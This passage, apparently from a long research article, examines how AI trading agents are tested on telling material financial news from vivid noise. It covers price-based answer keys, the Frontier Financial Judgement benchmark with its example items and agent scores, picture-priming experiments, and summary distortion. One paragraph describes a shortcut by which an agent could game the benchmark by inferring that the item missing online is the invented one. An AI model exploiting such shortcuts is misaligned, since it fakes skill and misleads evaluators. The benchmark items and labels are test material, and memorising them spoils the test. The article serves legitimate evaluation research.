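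The monthly data also miss short-lived mistakes. If investors sold the pump maker on a Tuesday and bought it back the following Monday, both moves would usually fall within the same month and cancel out.

Kargarzadeh and colleagues followed prices for 20 trading days after each event and found a similar difference between news about numbers and softer news. After they subtracted the neutral baseline, prices kept drifting in the direction of news about earnings, dividends, guidance and analysts' ratings, but tended to reverse after news about leadership or the wider economy. Prices also reversed after product launches in the main analysis, but not when the researchers compared launches with neutral coverage of other launches.

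Dehkordi and colleagues tested the tone of the coverage, which is closer to the lightning video. Coverage that d1-ultra rated as more promotional or sensational did not predict a reversal over the following week. The test covered large, closely followed companies for seven months and depended on one model's ratings, so it doesn't rule out overreaction to sensational news elsewhere.

There is therefore stronger evidence that prices underreact to dull, numerical news than that they overreact to dramatic news. For a tester who relies on prices, the loan notice could be a bigger problem than the lightning. The shares might fall only 0.5% at first and take weeks to fall the full 2%, so an agent that immediately sold the right amount would appear to have overreacted.

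The language models in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* could not tell whether the market had overreacted or underreacted to news. In 5,021 cases, d1-ultra's valuation implied that investors had reacted too little. On average, those shares had moved against the news on the day, and 20 trading days later they were still about one typical daily move against it.

### How a reader can agree with the market by following it

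Researchers also use price reactions to check whether a model understands news at all. *Track or Follow?* tested GPT-4.1 mini, released in April 2025, on news about the 100 most traded companies in the S&P 500. The model rated each item's expected effect on the company's business prospects on a five-level scale from clearly harmful to clearly helpful. The researchers ranked each week's items by these ratings and, separately, by the companies' abnormal returns over the day of the event and the next day, then correlated the two rankings.

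The correlation of 0.119 mentioned earlier is the average over 115 weeks. It is weak but clearly above zero. It was almost the same (0.115) in the 73 weeks after the model's release, when the model could not have learned the outcomes in training.

The researchers also compared the model's classification of events with the companies' 8-K filings, which American companies must submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission after certain important events. The AUC for earnings news was 0.833, so the model could usually identify such news, but this does not show that it could assess how much the earnings mattered.

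The publication times make the agreement with prices less impressive. Of the 2,709 earnings items that the researchers could match to a filing, 72% appeared after the filing, and the median delay was 32 minutes. Most of the price reaction that the model's output agreed with had happened before the article appeared, so the correlation with returns from the first trade after publication to the close of the next trading day was only 0.023.

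That timing allows a reader to agree with the market without understanding the event. Suppose the pump maker files its loan notice at 7:00 in the morning. By 7:30 its shares have fallen 2% in early trading, and at 7:32 a website runs the headline "Pump maker slides after lenders raise rate". The word "slides" shows that investors disliked the news, so even a model with no information about corporate loans will rate the development as harmful. The day's abnormal return will then confirm that rating.

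Many articles do reveal the price move in this way. Outside contributors mentioned it in 19.0% of their items, compared with 0.6% for the news service's own desk. Among the items that a simple text search flagged as reporting a move, the correlation between the model's answers and the two-day return was 0.341. Among the rest it was 0.089, and it was still 0.080 when the researchers used a second model to find more of the price reports. Reports of the price move therefore explain part of the agreement, but the model also drew some information from the events themselves.

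Dehkordi and colleagues removed price moves, company names and dates from the news before giving it to three commercial models. The models received the news available at 9:15 in the morning, 15 minutes before the market opened. Their readings still had a daily rank correlation of 0.074 to 0.077 with the move from the previous day's close to the opening price, but practically zero correlation with the move after the open. The overnight figure may be inflated, because the models came out after the test period and their training data may have included some of the events. Even so, the difference between the two correlations suggests that investors had already priced in whatever the models extracted from the news.

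An answer key should therefore measure returns in the window around the original event, even if the article came later. Returns measured from publication show whether someone could still profit from reading the article. They would make most late reports, including one about the loan notice, look immaterial because the price has already changed. Before showing the article to an agent, the tester should remove any mention of the price move, or the agent may copy the answer.

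Whether a late report is material also depends on what the agent already knows. If the agent read the company's filing at 7:00, the website's article at 7:32 adds nothing and should not change its valuation again. If it has not seen the filing, the article should change its estimate of the company's profits, though the share price has already fallen and there may be no reason to trade. A key that labels the event without accounting for what the agent has already read cannot distinguish these cases.

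### Choosing a yardstick

Besides looking at the immediate price move, testers can look for a later reversal, check the company's filings, ask analysts to label the news or see how it changes forecasts of the company's earnings. The table shows how each method might label the two items about the pump maker.

| Yardstick | Lightning strike | Loan notice |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate price move | Material, if enough viewers of the video sell | Immaterial, if the fall is within the stock's usual variation |
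| Later reversal | An overreaction, if the price recovers and nothing else moves it | Unclear, because a lasting fall could be the right size or still too small |
| Company filings | Immaterial, because no rule requires a filing | Material, if the new terms fall into a category that requires one |
| Analysts' labels | Immaterial, unless the analyst has seen the shares fall and looks for a reason | Material, if the analyst works out the cost |
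| Forecast earnings | Immaterial | Material, if analysts update their forecasts |

A later reversal is the most direct evidence that investors overreacted, but detecting one takes a lot of data. Over 20 trading days, the pump maker's abnormal return has a standard deviation of about 6.7%. A tester would need roughly 350 independent events to have an 80% chance of detecting an average reversal of one percentage point. Prices can also stay wrong for longer than the window, as EntreMed's may have done. Even when a price does reverse, fresh news may be the cause.

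Filings are useful because neither traders nor journalists write them, but they show only what type of event occurred, not how important it was. A director's planned retirement and a chief executive's sudden resignation can fall under the same filing category, and a competitor's breakthrough may require no filing from the company it threatens. In *Track or Follow?*, the model's classifications matched filings much less closely for deals (an AUC of 0.611) and management changes (0.557) than for earnings. The researchers attribute this to the coarse legal categories, so low agreement with filings does not necessarily mean that a model misread the news.

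Analysts can weigh details that no filing category captures, but their labels do not measure the same thing as prices. Aravinthakshan and colleagues compared both yardsticks on social media posts about companies facing shareholder lawsuits. One person labelled the sentiment of 400 posts. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, agreed with 86% of those labels. FinBERT, an older model trained on financial text, agreed with 54%, hardly better than chance, since about half of all the posts in the study were neutral. Yet when the researchers reduced every score to positive, neutral or negative, FinBERT's had the stronger correlation with the next day's abnormal returns, at −0.047 against −0.023 for Claude Haiku. (More negative posts came before lower returns, hence the minus signs.)

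This does not show that FinBERT reads news better, because the researchers did not test whether the two correlations differed by more than chance, and the calculations covered different sets of days. On a common set of days, the link between human agreement and returns depended on whether the scores recorded sentiment's strength or only its direction. The study also concerns sentiment, not materiality. Still, a tester who replaces one measure with the other could end up preferring a different model.

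Analysts should label the news without seeing what the shares did. Dehkordi and colleagues showed a model, d1-ultra, each day's price move and asked it how far the news explained the move. Adding its answers raised the explained share of the stocks' own variation from 0.82% to 15.8%. If the model had found the real causes, the moves it explained might have lasted longer than the others, but they did not. The experiment did not test people, but a person who knows that the shares fell 3% may find a reason just as easily.

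Forecast earnings come closest to the definition of materiality, because a company's value depends largely on its future profits. If no analyst changes a forecast after the lightning, that is good evidence that it doesn't matter. The weakness of this measure is that it relies on analysts, who Ke's study found overreact to some kinds of information and underreact to others. They may also update their forecasts late, or only for the next year or two, which would miss most of the value of an early-stage drug.

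Analysts and investors can make the same mistake. *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (2025) finds that the most optimistic forward-looking reports tend to follow bad news, and suggests that both analysts and the market may overreact to short-term setbacks. If so, the fall in the share price and the cut in forecasts would both be too large, but they would seem to confirm each other.

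For immaterial items, a tester can avoid most of these problems without price data by choosing events with a known, tiny cost, such as a broken sign, and comparing that cost with the company's value. Material items are harder to label. A reasonable approach is to use items for which the filing, the change in forecasts and the direction of the price move all agree, and to treat the label as evidence that the item mattered, not as a measure of how much.

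Many items will satisfy neither rule, and leaving them all out would make the test easier than a real news feed. The tester can still use them by presenting the same facts in a vivid version and a dull one, because any systematic difference between the agent's responses to the two is an error, even if the tester doesn't know whether the news mattered.

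## Can agents tell material news from noise?

A tester can avoid using share prices by asking analysts to invent the news and write the answer key at the same time. Harris did this for *Frontier Financial Judgement*, a benchmark released in July 2026. The benchmark is probably the most direct published test of whether an agent can pick out the few items in a feed that matter.

### How the benchmark works

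Professional equity and hedge fund analysts designed 82 plausible events at companies in the semiconductor supply chain, including NVIDIA, ASML, Ciena and Infineon. For each event, the analyst supplied a description, supporting evidence, the correct labels and the reasons for them. A language model turned this material into an article in the style of breaking news, market commentary or an analysis note, and padded it with general background on the company. Templates then added the menus, advertisements and footers of a real web page.

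The agent receives the invented article in a bundle with five real, recent articles and two older company documents. It judges 82 bundles of eight items each, or 656 items in total. The instructions come from an imaginary analyst who is briefing a busy sales team and wants to pass on only new information that could change the company's valuation.

The agent gives every item three labels. Newness is whether the item contains a substantive development that was not already public. Importance is how much the new information should affect the company's valuation, and can be none, low, medium or high. It is close to materiality, except that old news normally rates "none" however much it mattered when it first came out. Direction is positive, negative, neutral or unclear. In borderline cases, the analysts could accept more than one answer for importance or direction.

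In one event, a customer replaces €2.1 billion of orders for a supplier's advanced machines with €1.25 billion of simpler machines and €150 million of upgrades. The supplier loses €700 million of orders, although the news that the customer is staying sounds reassuring. In another event, a company's finance chief tells an interviewer that memory prices could move its second-quarter gross margin by up to half a percentage point. The company had already disclosed this, so the correct labels are not new, no importance and neutral.

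An agent can't judge whether news is new without knowing what was already public, so it needs to search the web. If the news were real, a search could also turn up later coverage, analysts' comments and the share price reaction, all of which would reveal the answer. The agent can look up the company's earlier guidance on margins, but it can't find out how investors reacted to the finance chief's remarks, because the interview is invented.

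An agent could still get around this protection by finding the five real articles online but not the invented one, and concluding that the missing article is the one that matters. Harris's instructions tell agents not to treat a missing online match as evidence that an item is false, already known or unimportant, but they do not rule out the opposite inference. The shortcut would fail on the events that repeat old news, because those articles are not online either.

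The benchmark will also age. Harris froze the cases on 17 July 2026 and told agents to ignore anything later, but an agent tested in December could easily come across five more months of company announcements.

### What the agents got right

Harris tested 14 agents, each combining a model with software that let it search the web and read files. The best, GPT-5.5, matched all three labels on 43 of 82 events, or 52.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol matched 42. With only 82 events, the top score has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the test cannot show which of these two is better.

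The table shows the results for eight of the agents. A false positive is a real article or old document that the agent called new and rated at least low in importance.

| Agent | All three labels correct | False positives, all real items | False positives, recent articles only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4% | 6.4% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 46.3% | 5.1% | 7.1% |
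| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.7% | 14.6% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.2% | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.2% | 17.2% | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0% | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.6% | 32.2% | 44.9% |

On average, the 14 agents judged newness correctly in 65.2% of decisions, direction in 54.0% and importance in 49.0%. These averages count unusable answers as wrong, and one agent, Nemotron 3 Super, gave usable answers in only 28 of its 82 cases. Without it, the figures rise to about 69%, 57% and 52%. With or without it, agents were least accurate on importance and most accurate on newness.

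High newness scores are weak evidence of skill because 64 of the 82 events were new. An agent that called every event new would have scored 78.0%, and only GPT-5.5, at 80.5%, did better. However, calling everything new would also have produced false positives on many of the real articles. An agent that called every item old and unimportant would have had no false positives and could still have matched all three labels on up to 22.0% of events. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B matched all three on 22.0% of events, and Qwen3.7 Plus did so on 20.7%.

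Agents matched all three labels on 57.9% of the old-news events but only 29.2% of the new ones. Old news is easier because the same three labels fit most of it. GPT-5.5 did better than Sol on new events (50.0% against 43.8%) and worse on old ones (61.1% against 77.8%), so the ranking depends on the mix of events. Old news made up 22% of the events. At the same success rates, Sol would have come first if that share had been above about 27%. Real feeds often repeat news, so Sol may be the better choice for filtering them.

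Almost all of the false positives, 1,132 of 1,145, came from recent articles. Agents flagged 20.9% of the recent articles and 0.6% of the old company documents. An agent can easily recognize that last year's annual report is not news, but has more trouble with an article published this morning that rewrites yesterday's announcement. Fedyk and Hodson found that finance professionals also struggle with recombined old facts.

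An agent's score on the invented events is a poor predictor of how many false positives it will produce. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 differed by one of the 246 individual labels, but Opus had more than four times as many false positives. GPT-5.4 ran ten times as many searches, which may have helped it find the earlier version of a story. But searching can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Terra had a 5.1% false-positive rate with 563 searches, while MiMo-V2.5 had a 20.6% rate with 1,120. The OpenAI models also ran in different software from the Claude models, which may explain some of the gap.

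GPT-5.6 Luna's 14.6% matters for small investors because Robinhood offers its customers a later model from the same line, GPT-6 Luna, for free, though that model may well do better.

### Two mistakes the agents shared

In one event, a company changes its profit margin forecast from "around 20%" to "up to 20%", so 20% is now the maximum rather than the target. If "around 20%" means 19% to 21% and "up to 20%" means 18% to 20%, the midpoint falls from 20% to 19%. With unchanged sales, that cuts expected profit by 5%. The analysts labelled the change new, highly important and negative.

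None of the 14 agents got all three labels right, and 11 labeled the article old news of no importance. Those 11 matched the company, period, measure and number to the earlier forecast but missed the change in the wording around the number. One of the other three identified the change and gave it an acceptable importance rating, but labeled it good news.

Models can often identify small changes to the meaning of financial news when they can compare both versions. In *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1,826 paragraphs of real financial news and made small edits that altered their meaning, such as raising a growth figure from 8% to 28% or changing the stated cause of a loss. When models had to judge whether a single paragraph was genuine, the best was right 53.6% of the time without worked examples, compared with about 50% for guessing. When they saw the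 original and edited versions together, they correctly named the type of edit in 85% to 97% of cases.

The second task is easier partly because the model knows that something has changed. Jiang and colleagues also used older models, such as GPT-4.1, than Harris did. Still, the contrast suggests a simple fix. After an agent finds a company's previous forecast, its developer could have it list every difference between the old and new wording before deciding whether the news is old.

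The second mistake all 14 agents shared was labelling a negative forecast positive. An article reported that a company expected revenue in its next first quarter to be 10% higher than a year earlier. The agents correctly labelled the forecast new, but they missed that the figures implied revenue would fall by at least 9% from the previous quarter. The company had earlier said it would rise. The analysts labelled the news highly important and negative.

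A company's revenue can be up 10% on the year and down 9% on the quarter at the same time. This happens if revenue was €100 million in the first quarter of last year, €121 million in the fourth, and €110 million in the new first quarter. Investors who expected more than €121 million would be disappointed. To see this, an agent has to look up the previous quarter's revenue and the company's earlier guidance, then compare them with a figure that the article presents as good news.

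A developer who took a majority vote among several models would have got both of these events wrong. Voting removes mistakes that models make independently, but here the models made the same mistakes.

### What false alarms cost

False positives do more damage in a real feed than their rates suggest, because so few items are material. Suppose a feed carries 1,000 items a day, of which 20 are material, and an agent catches 16 of the 20. The other 980 items are all chances for a false alarm. The share of the agent's alerts that are worth having, known as its precision, is:

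> precision = material items caught ÷ (material items caught + false alarms)

At Sol's false-positive rate of 1.0%, the agent raises about 10 false alarms, so 16 of its 26 alarms are correct, a precision of 62%. At Sonnet's rate of 32.2%, it raises about 316 false alarms, and its precision is 5%. At GPT-5.5's rate of 6.4%, it raises about 63, and its precision is 20%.

An agent with a 32.2% false-alarm rate gains little precision by catching more of the material news. Catching all 20 material items instead of 16 would increase its precision only from 5% to 6%. To reach 80% precision with 16 caught, it could raise only four false alarms a day, a rate of 0.4%. None of the 14 agents achieved a rate that low.

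These calculations overstate the agents' precision because the overall rates include old company documents, which agents almost never flagged and which a live news feed would rarely contain. Based on the rates for recent articles alone, Sol's precision would be about 57% and Sonnet's 3.5%.

A person who spends two minutes checking each false alarm needs 20 minutes for 10 of them and more than ten hours for 316. If an agent trades without approval, nobody discards the false alarms. If each one leads to a $10,000 trade that costs 10 basis points, the agent wastes about $100 a day on 10 false alarms and $3,160 on 316, before counting any losses on the positions.

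Reading everything can also be expensive. At the prices Harris recorded, reading 1,000 items a day would cost about $116 daily with GPT-5.5 and $315 with Claude Opus 4.8, but only $1.50 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's false-positive rate was 19.0%, so a developer could use it for a first pass and send the items it flags to a more careful model. The second model could remove false alarms, but it would not receive any material items DeepSeek missed.

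*Streaming Knowledge Compilation* (Huerta, 2026) found a similar problem with real news about 39 of the largest American companies. Huerta counted an article as material if the company's shares were more than twice as volatile over the next five trading days as the average for the group. About 7% of articles met this standard. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, flagged 55.6% of them without any training for the task. But only 9.2% of the articles it flagged were material, not much better than the roughly 7% expected from picking articles at random.

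The model's accuracy was 57.2%, while a rule that labeled every article immaterial would have been 92.8% accurate. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a news filter, because a filter that never flags anything can score highest. Huerta's standard is also rough because it compares each company with the group rather than with its own past. As a result, it labels ordinary articles about a volatile technology company as material and can miss important news about a steady one.

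### How far to trust the scores

The false-positive rates are approximate because no analyst checked the real articles in Harris's bundles one by one. Harris collected up to 50 search results per company from the preceding three days, kept 25 relevant ones, and drew five of those for each bundle. Some of these articles may have carried important news. On 15 July, two days before the cases were frozen, ASML raised its 2026 sales forecast to between €43 billion and €45 billion, up from between €34 billion and €39 billion, according to Xinhua's *ASML raises 2026 sales forecast on strong AI-driven chip demand* (2026).

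If a bundle included an article about that forecast, flagging it would have counted as a false positive. That would be fair under the instructions, since the forecast was already public by 17 July. But the news was material, and an investor who had been away for two days would have wanted to see it. The bundles also reuse articles, so one misjudged article can count against an agent many times.

The 18 old-news events provide a partial check, because analysts did label those. Sol matched all three labels on 77.8% of them and Sonnet on 50.0%, which fits the difference in their false-positive rates. But Opus matched GPT-5.6 Luna at 72.2%, even though Opus's false-positive rate was much higher. The real articles may have been difficult in a way that the invented ones were not, or some of what Opus flagged may have deserved attention. With only 18 events, the result could also be due to chance.

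The analysts' labels are open to dispute. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) graded valuation models that different professionals had built for the same company against one another. In the median comparison, a third of the quantities agreed within standard tolerances. The estimated share prices came within 10% of each other in 24% of comparisons. Analysts would probably agree more often on Harris's broad labels than on exact figures, but Harris did not report how a second analyst would score on the 82 events. A score of 52.4% might therefore be closer to human performance than it sounds.

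Lu and colleagues did test people as well as agents on their own benchmark, which required building a complete valuation of a company from three years of accounts. Senior analysts averaged 88.3 out of 100, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. Claude Fable 5, the best of 24 agents, scored 53.4. All the agents were better at building the spreadsheet than at choosing sensible assumptions for it, which is consistent with Harris's finding that importance is the hardest label.

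Harris's results cover one industry, one prompt and one attempt per agent at a medium reasoning setting. The prompt alone could make a large difference. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026) tested versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini on six tasks that the hedge fund's investors do routinely, such as deciding which articles are worth reading. The models averaged about 50% accuracy when the prompt only stated the task. Instructions written by experts raised this to the mid-70s, but no model reached 80% even with the best prompts.

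One helpful change was to replace the choice between relevant and irrelevant with three options: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. An article about a small company's stock market listing is financial news, but it is of little use to a fund that bets on whole economies. A model can't be expected to sort such articles correctly unless it is told who will use them, and neither can a trading agent whose instructions leave out its mandate.

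The agents in Harris's test are also older than the strongest models of December 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 appear to have no published scores. Recent progress on the test was uneven. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the share of events with all three labels correct rose by 12 percentage points, but false positives also rose slightly. GPT-5.6 Sol then cut false positives from 6.4% to 1.0% but did no better on the labels.

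The larger limitation for studying vivid news is that most of the noise in the bundles is derivative: repeated announcements, commentary on old facts, and news about companies weakly connected to the one in question. The invented events are no more vivid, and the most dramatic type is probably a short seller's accusation that a company has inflated its sales. None of the examples resembles lightning striking a sign. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents tell relevant news from irrelevant news, and an agent with Sol's low false-positive rate could still overreact to an event like the lightning strike.

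The revenue forecast comes closest to testing salience, because the article put the favourable comparison in its headline and left the reader to calculate the unfavourable one. All 14 agents followed the headline, but they may have done so because the calculation was difficult, not because the headline drew their attention. A second version of the article, with the same figures but the quarterly decline in the headline, would have separated the two explanations, but Harris did not have one.

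## Experiments that change only the irrelevant details

Researchers have applied the idea behind the paired test to pictures, charts, labels and summaries more often than to news stories. Many of their experiments use simple choices with known odds, which makes errors easy to measure, but these choices differ somewhat from those a trading agent faces.

### A bet that follows an irrelevant picture

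Zheng had GPT models choose between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that either paid or lost $10, a choice that has a correct answer. Eight models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.4, each played 100 games of six rounds, choosing once per round. The stock was either good or bad for the whole game. A good stock had a 75% chance of paying $10 in each round, and a bad one had a 25% chance. The model had to work out from the payoffs which type it faced.

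If the stock has paid $10 in k of the n rounds so far, Bayes' rule gives the exact answer:

> probability that the stock is good = 1 / (1 + 3^(n − 2k))

The probability starts at 50%, rises to 75% after one payment of $10, and reaches 90% after two in a row. If a model estimates the probability at p, the stock's expected payoff is 10p − 5 dollars, which is more than the bond's $3 only if p is above 80%. To maximize its expected payoff, the model should therefore still take the bond after one good round and switch to the stock after two.

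Before each choice, the model received a picture and described the past events or memories that the picture brought to mind. Zheng had collected 691 pictures, including scenes of triumph, a murder scene, a crying basketball player and a plain desk. Ten volunteers rated each from −2 (most negative emotions) to +2 (most positive). The instructions stated that the picture had nothing to do with the investment. After each choice, the model was told what the stock had paid and estimated the probability that the stock was good.

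The models chose the stock less than 40% of the time after the most negative pictures and about 52% of the time after the most positive. Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups by rating and found that each step up raised the chance of choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points, after controlling for earlier payoffs, choices and beliefs. Zheng multiplied this by ten to get the paper's main figure of 16.8 points, but only nine steps separate the bottom group from the top, so 15.1 points is a better estimate of the difference. The probability estimates rose by 0.03 points per step, which is indistinguishable from zero.

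Pictures about financial markets had the largest effect, but pictures of sport, weather and terrorism also changed the models' choices. One model, shown a picture of Michael Jordan and LeBron James crying, recalled a basketball team losing a championship and then chose the bond.

The experiment measures whether an emotion is positive or negative, not how strong it is. Negative and positive pictures pushed the models in opposite directions, even though a murder scene and a triumph are both more vivid than a desk, so vividness alone can't explain the effect. A news test should therefore include cheerful stories as well as alarming ones. An agent that buys shares after a film star visits the pump factory has made the same kind of mistake as one that sells after the lightning strike.

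### Why asking for a forecast is not enough

A tester who asked these models only for probabilities would have found almost nothing wrong. A news-reading agent might likewise sell the pump maker's shares after the lightning strike, even while correctly saying that the strike will not affect the company's profits.

The models chose the stock much more often than their own estimates justified, even when Zheng removed the pictures, so the pictures explain only part of the gap between belief and choice. Caution can't explain the rest, because a cautious investor would want a probability even higher than 80% before giving up a guaranteed $3. Renaming the stock and bond "Asset 1" and "Asset 2" did not close the gap, and neither did telling the models to base the choice only on their stated probability.

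The order of the questions also explains part of the result. The models made their choice soon after describing the picture, but estimated the probability only after seeing the round's payoff. When Zheng asked for the probability directly after the picture, more positive pictures also raised the estimates slightly, though they still affected the choices much more. To learn whether a story has changed an agent's forecast, a tester should ask for the forecast immediately after the story, in a separate run from the trade.

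### The memory explanation

Zheng's explanation is that a picture leads the model to recall related events, which then influence its choice. For example, a picture of a smiling Warren Buffett with piles of cash might lead it to recall a rising stock market, making the stock seem more attractive without changing the estimated odds.

Each picture appeared about seven times on average, so Zheng could compare different descriptions of the same picture. A model was more likely to choose the stock when its description was more positive. After Zheng accounted for the tone of the descriptions, the volunteers' ratings no longer had a significant effect. This fits the explanation, though the pattern was clear only for positive pictures.

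It falls short of proof because Zheng did not assign the descriptions at random. Something earlier in the conversation could have made both the description and the choice more positive, although the analysis controlled for previous payoffs and beliefs. The models also had to write down their memories, and that text was still in the conversation when they chose. An agent that goes straight from a news story to a position may never produce such text, so the experiment is closer to an agent that first writes itself a summary of the day's news. The check without pictures also removed the descriptions, so it cannot show what effect a picture has on its own.

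Zheng also changed the text a model had learned from, training one copy of GPT-4o mini on 5,287 invented positive financial news stories and another on 4,713 invented negative ones. In the same bet, the first copy chose the stock 59% of the time and the second 34%. Two more copies, trained on positive or negative restaurant reviews, chose it 51% and 42% of the time. Restaurant reviews contain no information about shares, so at least some of the difference must come from their tone.

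These copies saw short texts before each choice instead of pictures, which OpenAI did not allow for models trained in this way. The texts were either financial news or restaurant reviews, and positive ones again made the copies more likely to choose the stock. This part of the study is the most like a news feed, but the texts had no connection to the stock in the bet, whereas the lightning strike happened to the pump maker.

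The four copies then rated real headlines about large American companies as good or bad for the share price. The copy trained on positive financial news gave higher scores than the one trained on negative news. The headline "Nordson Corp Updates Annual Guidance" does not indicate whether the guidance went up or down. Zheng's positive copy rated it good, and the negative copy rated it bad.

The copies disagreed most about headlines that were ambiguous, less new or less relevant to the company, and least about those with precise numbers. This suggests that a model's general optimism or pessimism affects its answer most when the news is immaterial. A tester should therefore check whether an agent reads dull, neutral headlines as good or bad before testing it on vivid ones.

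### Newer models were much harder to sway

The average effect was 1.68 points per step, but it differed greatly between model generations. Each step up in the picture ratings made the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models 2.44 points more likely to choose the stock, but the three GPT-5.4 models only 0.31 points more likely. From the bottom group of pictures to the top, that adds up to about 22 points for the older models and 3 for the newer ones. Judging by the published margins of error, the 3-point difference could be due to chance.

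The effect was also larger when the models had expressed low confidence in their previous estimate, at 2.96 points per step compared with 1.08 otherwise. An experiment that gives the model clear evidence about an investment could therefore make it look more reliable than it would be when the news is mixed.

The result for GPT-5.4 is encouraging, and the leading models of late 2026 are newer still, so they may not share GPT-4o's weakness. But the result doesn't rule that weakness out, because GPT-5.4 might ignore a picture that the instructions call irrelevant and still react to a dramatic story in a feed labelled as company news.

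### Larger models and price charts

More capable models do not do better on every test. Bini and colleagues gave forecasting and investment tasks to six models from 2023 and 2024. They treated GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro as large models, and GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash as their smaller counterparts. The comparison is least certain for GPT-4o, because the researchers had no figure for its size.

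The forecasting task used randomly generated series in which each value equals a fixed fraction of the previous one plus random noise. The models received a chart of 40 values and forecast the next ones. If the fraction is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 10. A model that forecasts 25 overreacts to the latest value, because it behaves as if the fraction were 0.5.

The large models' forecasts of the next value implied a fraction close to the true one. The small models' forecasts implied a fraction that was too high, especially when the true one was low, and people tend to make the same error. But the large models also made it when they forecast five steps ahead, and when the researchers told them the general form of the rule behind the series but not the fraction itself, even though this information should have made the task easier. An agent could therefore pass a test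 on tomorrow's profits or prices and still overreact in its long-term forecasts.

The investment task tested whether eye-catching parts of a price chart influence how much a model invests. The researchers showed each model 1,000 charts of real stocks' 2017 prices, four times each, and asked how much of 1,000 units of money it would put into the stock for a year. An algorithm estimated which parts of each chart draw the eye. The measure of visual salience averages the stock's daily returns, giving more weight to those parts. In an earlier experiment, people invested more when this measure was higher.

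Bini and colleagues report that larger models behaved more like people on this task. The table shows the estimated effect of visual salience on the share of money invested. Each larger model's figure is the smaller model's effect plus the published difference.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT | −0.0105 | −0.0016 |
| Claude | −0.0002 | 0.0171 |
| Gemini | −0.0301 | −0.0076 |

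The effect of visual salience on investment was higher for the larger model in every family, though the difference was not statistically significant for GPT. Only Claude 3 Opus, like people, invested more when visual salience was higher. The effect was practically zero for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, and negative for both Gemini models. "More human-like" therefore mostly means that the larger models avoided visually salient stocks less. Bini and colleagues suggest that avoiding these stocks may be rational because other investors overpay for them, but the results do not show that the models avoided them for this reason.

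The task also varied the economic facts. The charts showed different stocks with different returns, so the researchers had to separate the effect of salience from everything else statistically. Showing the same returns in two different ways would be a cleaner test.

### Overreaction to past prices

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, showed GPT-4o a stock's history either as a line of prices or as bars of returns, using 500 cases of a stock in a particular month. GPT-4o's forecasts were more optimistic when it saw returns, whereas people in an earlier experiment were more optimistic when they saw prices. A model can therefore react to an irrelevant change in presentation without copying the human error.

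The main experiment used 1,283 contests in which people had ranked ten stocks by how well they expected each to do the following week. GPT-4o received the stocks' returns for the previous 12 weeks, without company names, and ranked the stocks itself. It gave the most weight to the latest weeks and favoured recent winners. In these data, recent winners tended to do worse the following week, so on average the stocks GPT-4o ranked higher did worse than those it ranked lower.

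When the researchers relabelled the same numbers as changes in a company's quarterly cash flow, GPT-4o extrapolated them in much the same way. It also kept extrapolating in simulated data where gains and losses tended to alternate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's forecasts for the whole stock market had correlations of 0.74 and 0.67 with GPT-4o's, so the pattern is not limited to one company's models.

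This is overreaction to prices rather than news, but it can easily distort a news test. Suppose the pump maker's shares fall 3% on the morning of the lightning strike and the agent sells. It may have ignored the lightning and predicted that the fall would continue. In a paired test, both runs contain the same price history, so this reaction cancels out unless the article about the lightning also mentions the fall.

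### What summaries leave out

In many agents, a summary determines which details reach the model that makes the decision. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often summaries change an investment judgement. They used the management discussion from 300 quarterly reports and the transcripts of 297 earnings calls, all from large American companies in 2025. GPT-5.4 mini summarised each document to less than 5% of its length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then read either the original or the summary and judged whether the outlook for the stock was good, neutral or bad.

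The judgement changed for 31.5% of the quarterly reports and 24.9% of the calls. As a control, the same models read the original documents a second time, and 7.0% and 5.7% of the judgements changed. Most of the changes therefore came from the summaries rather than random variation.

To find out why, the researchers broke the documents into individual facts and separated the main results from the context needed to interpret them, such as caveats, comparisons and offsetting news. Context made up 25% of the facts in the quarterly reports but only 9% in the summaries. Putting the missing context back into the summaries that had changed a judgement restored the original judgement in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of routine or random facts restored it in 16% to 19%.

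The gap was narrower for earnings calls, at 33% against 19% to 27%. Missing context therefore explains some of the changed judgements, but most stayed changed after the researchers restored the context.

The choice of summarising model also mattered. Lee and colleagues compared four and found that, on average, two models led to different judgements on about a quarter of the documents. Replacing the model that writes an agent's summaries may therefore change how the agent trades, even if the model that makes the decisions stays the same.

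The documents came from companies, not news sites, and the study counts a judgement as correct if it matches the same model's judgement from the full text, which may also have misled the model. A tester can still use the method on the lightning story. If an agent sells after reading a summary of the story but holds after reading the full article, the tester can add the spokesman's confirmation that the factory is running to the summary and see whether the agent still sells.

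### When more text makes answers worse

Giving the agent every article in full would avoid bad summaries, but the extra text could make its predictions less accurate. Attila Balogh, Antoine Didisheim, Luciano Somoza and Hanqing Tian had language models forecast earnings from company calls and predict how the market would react to news about individual stocks. According to the ESSEC-Amundi Chair's *LLMs Limits in Finance* (2025), accuracy in both tasks rose at first as the models received more context, then fell. This result is about the amount of text, so it does not show whether a dramatic article reduces accuracy more than a dull one of the same length.

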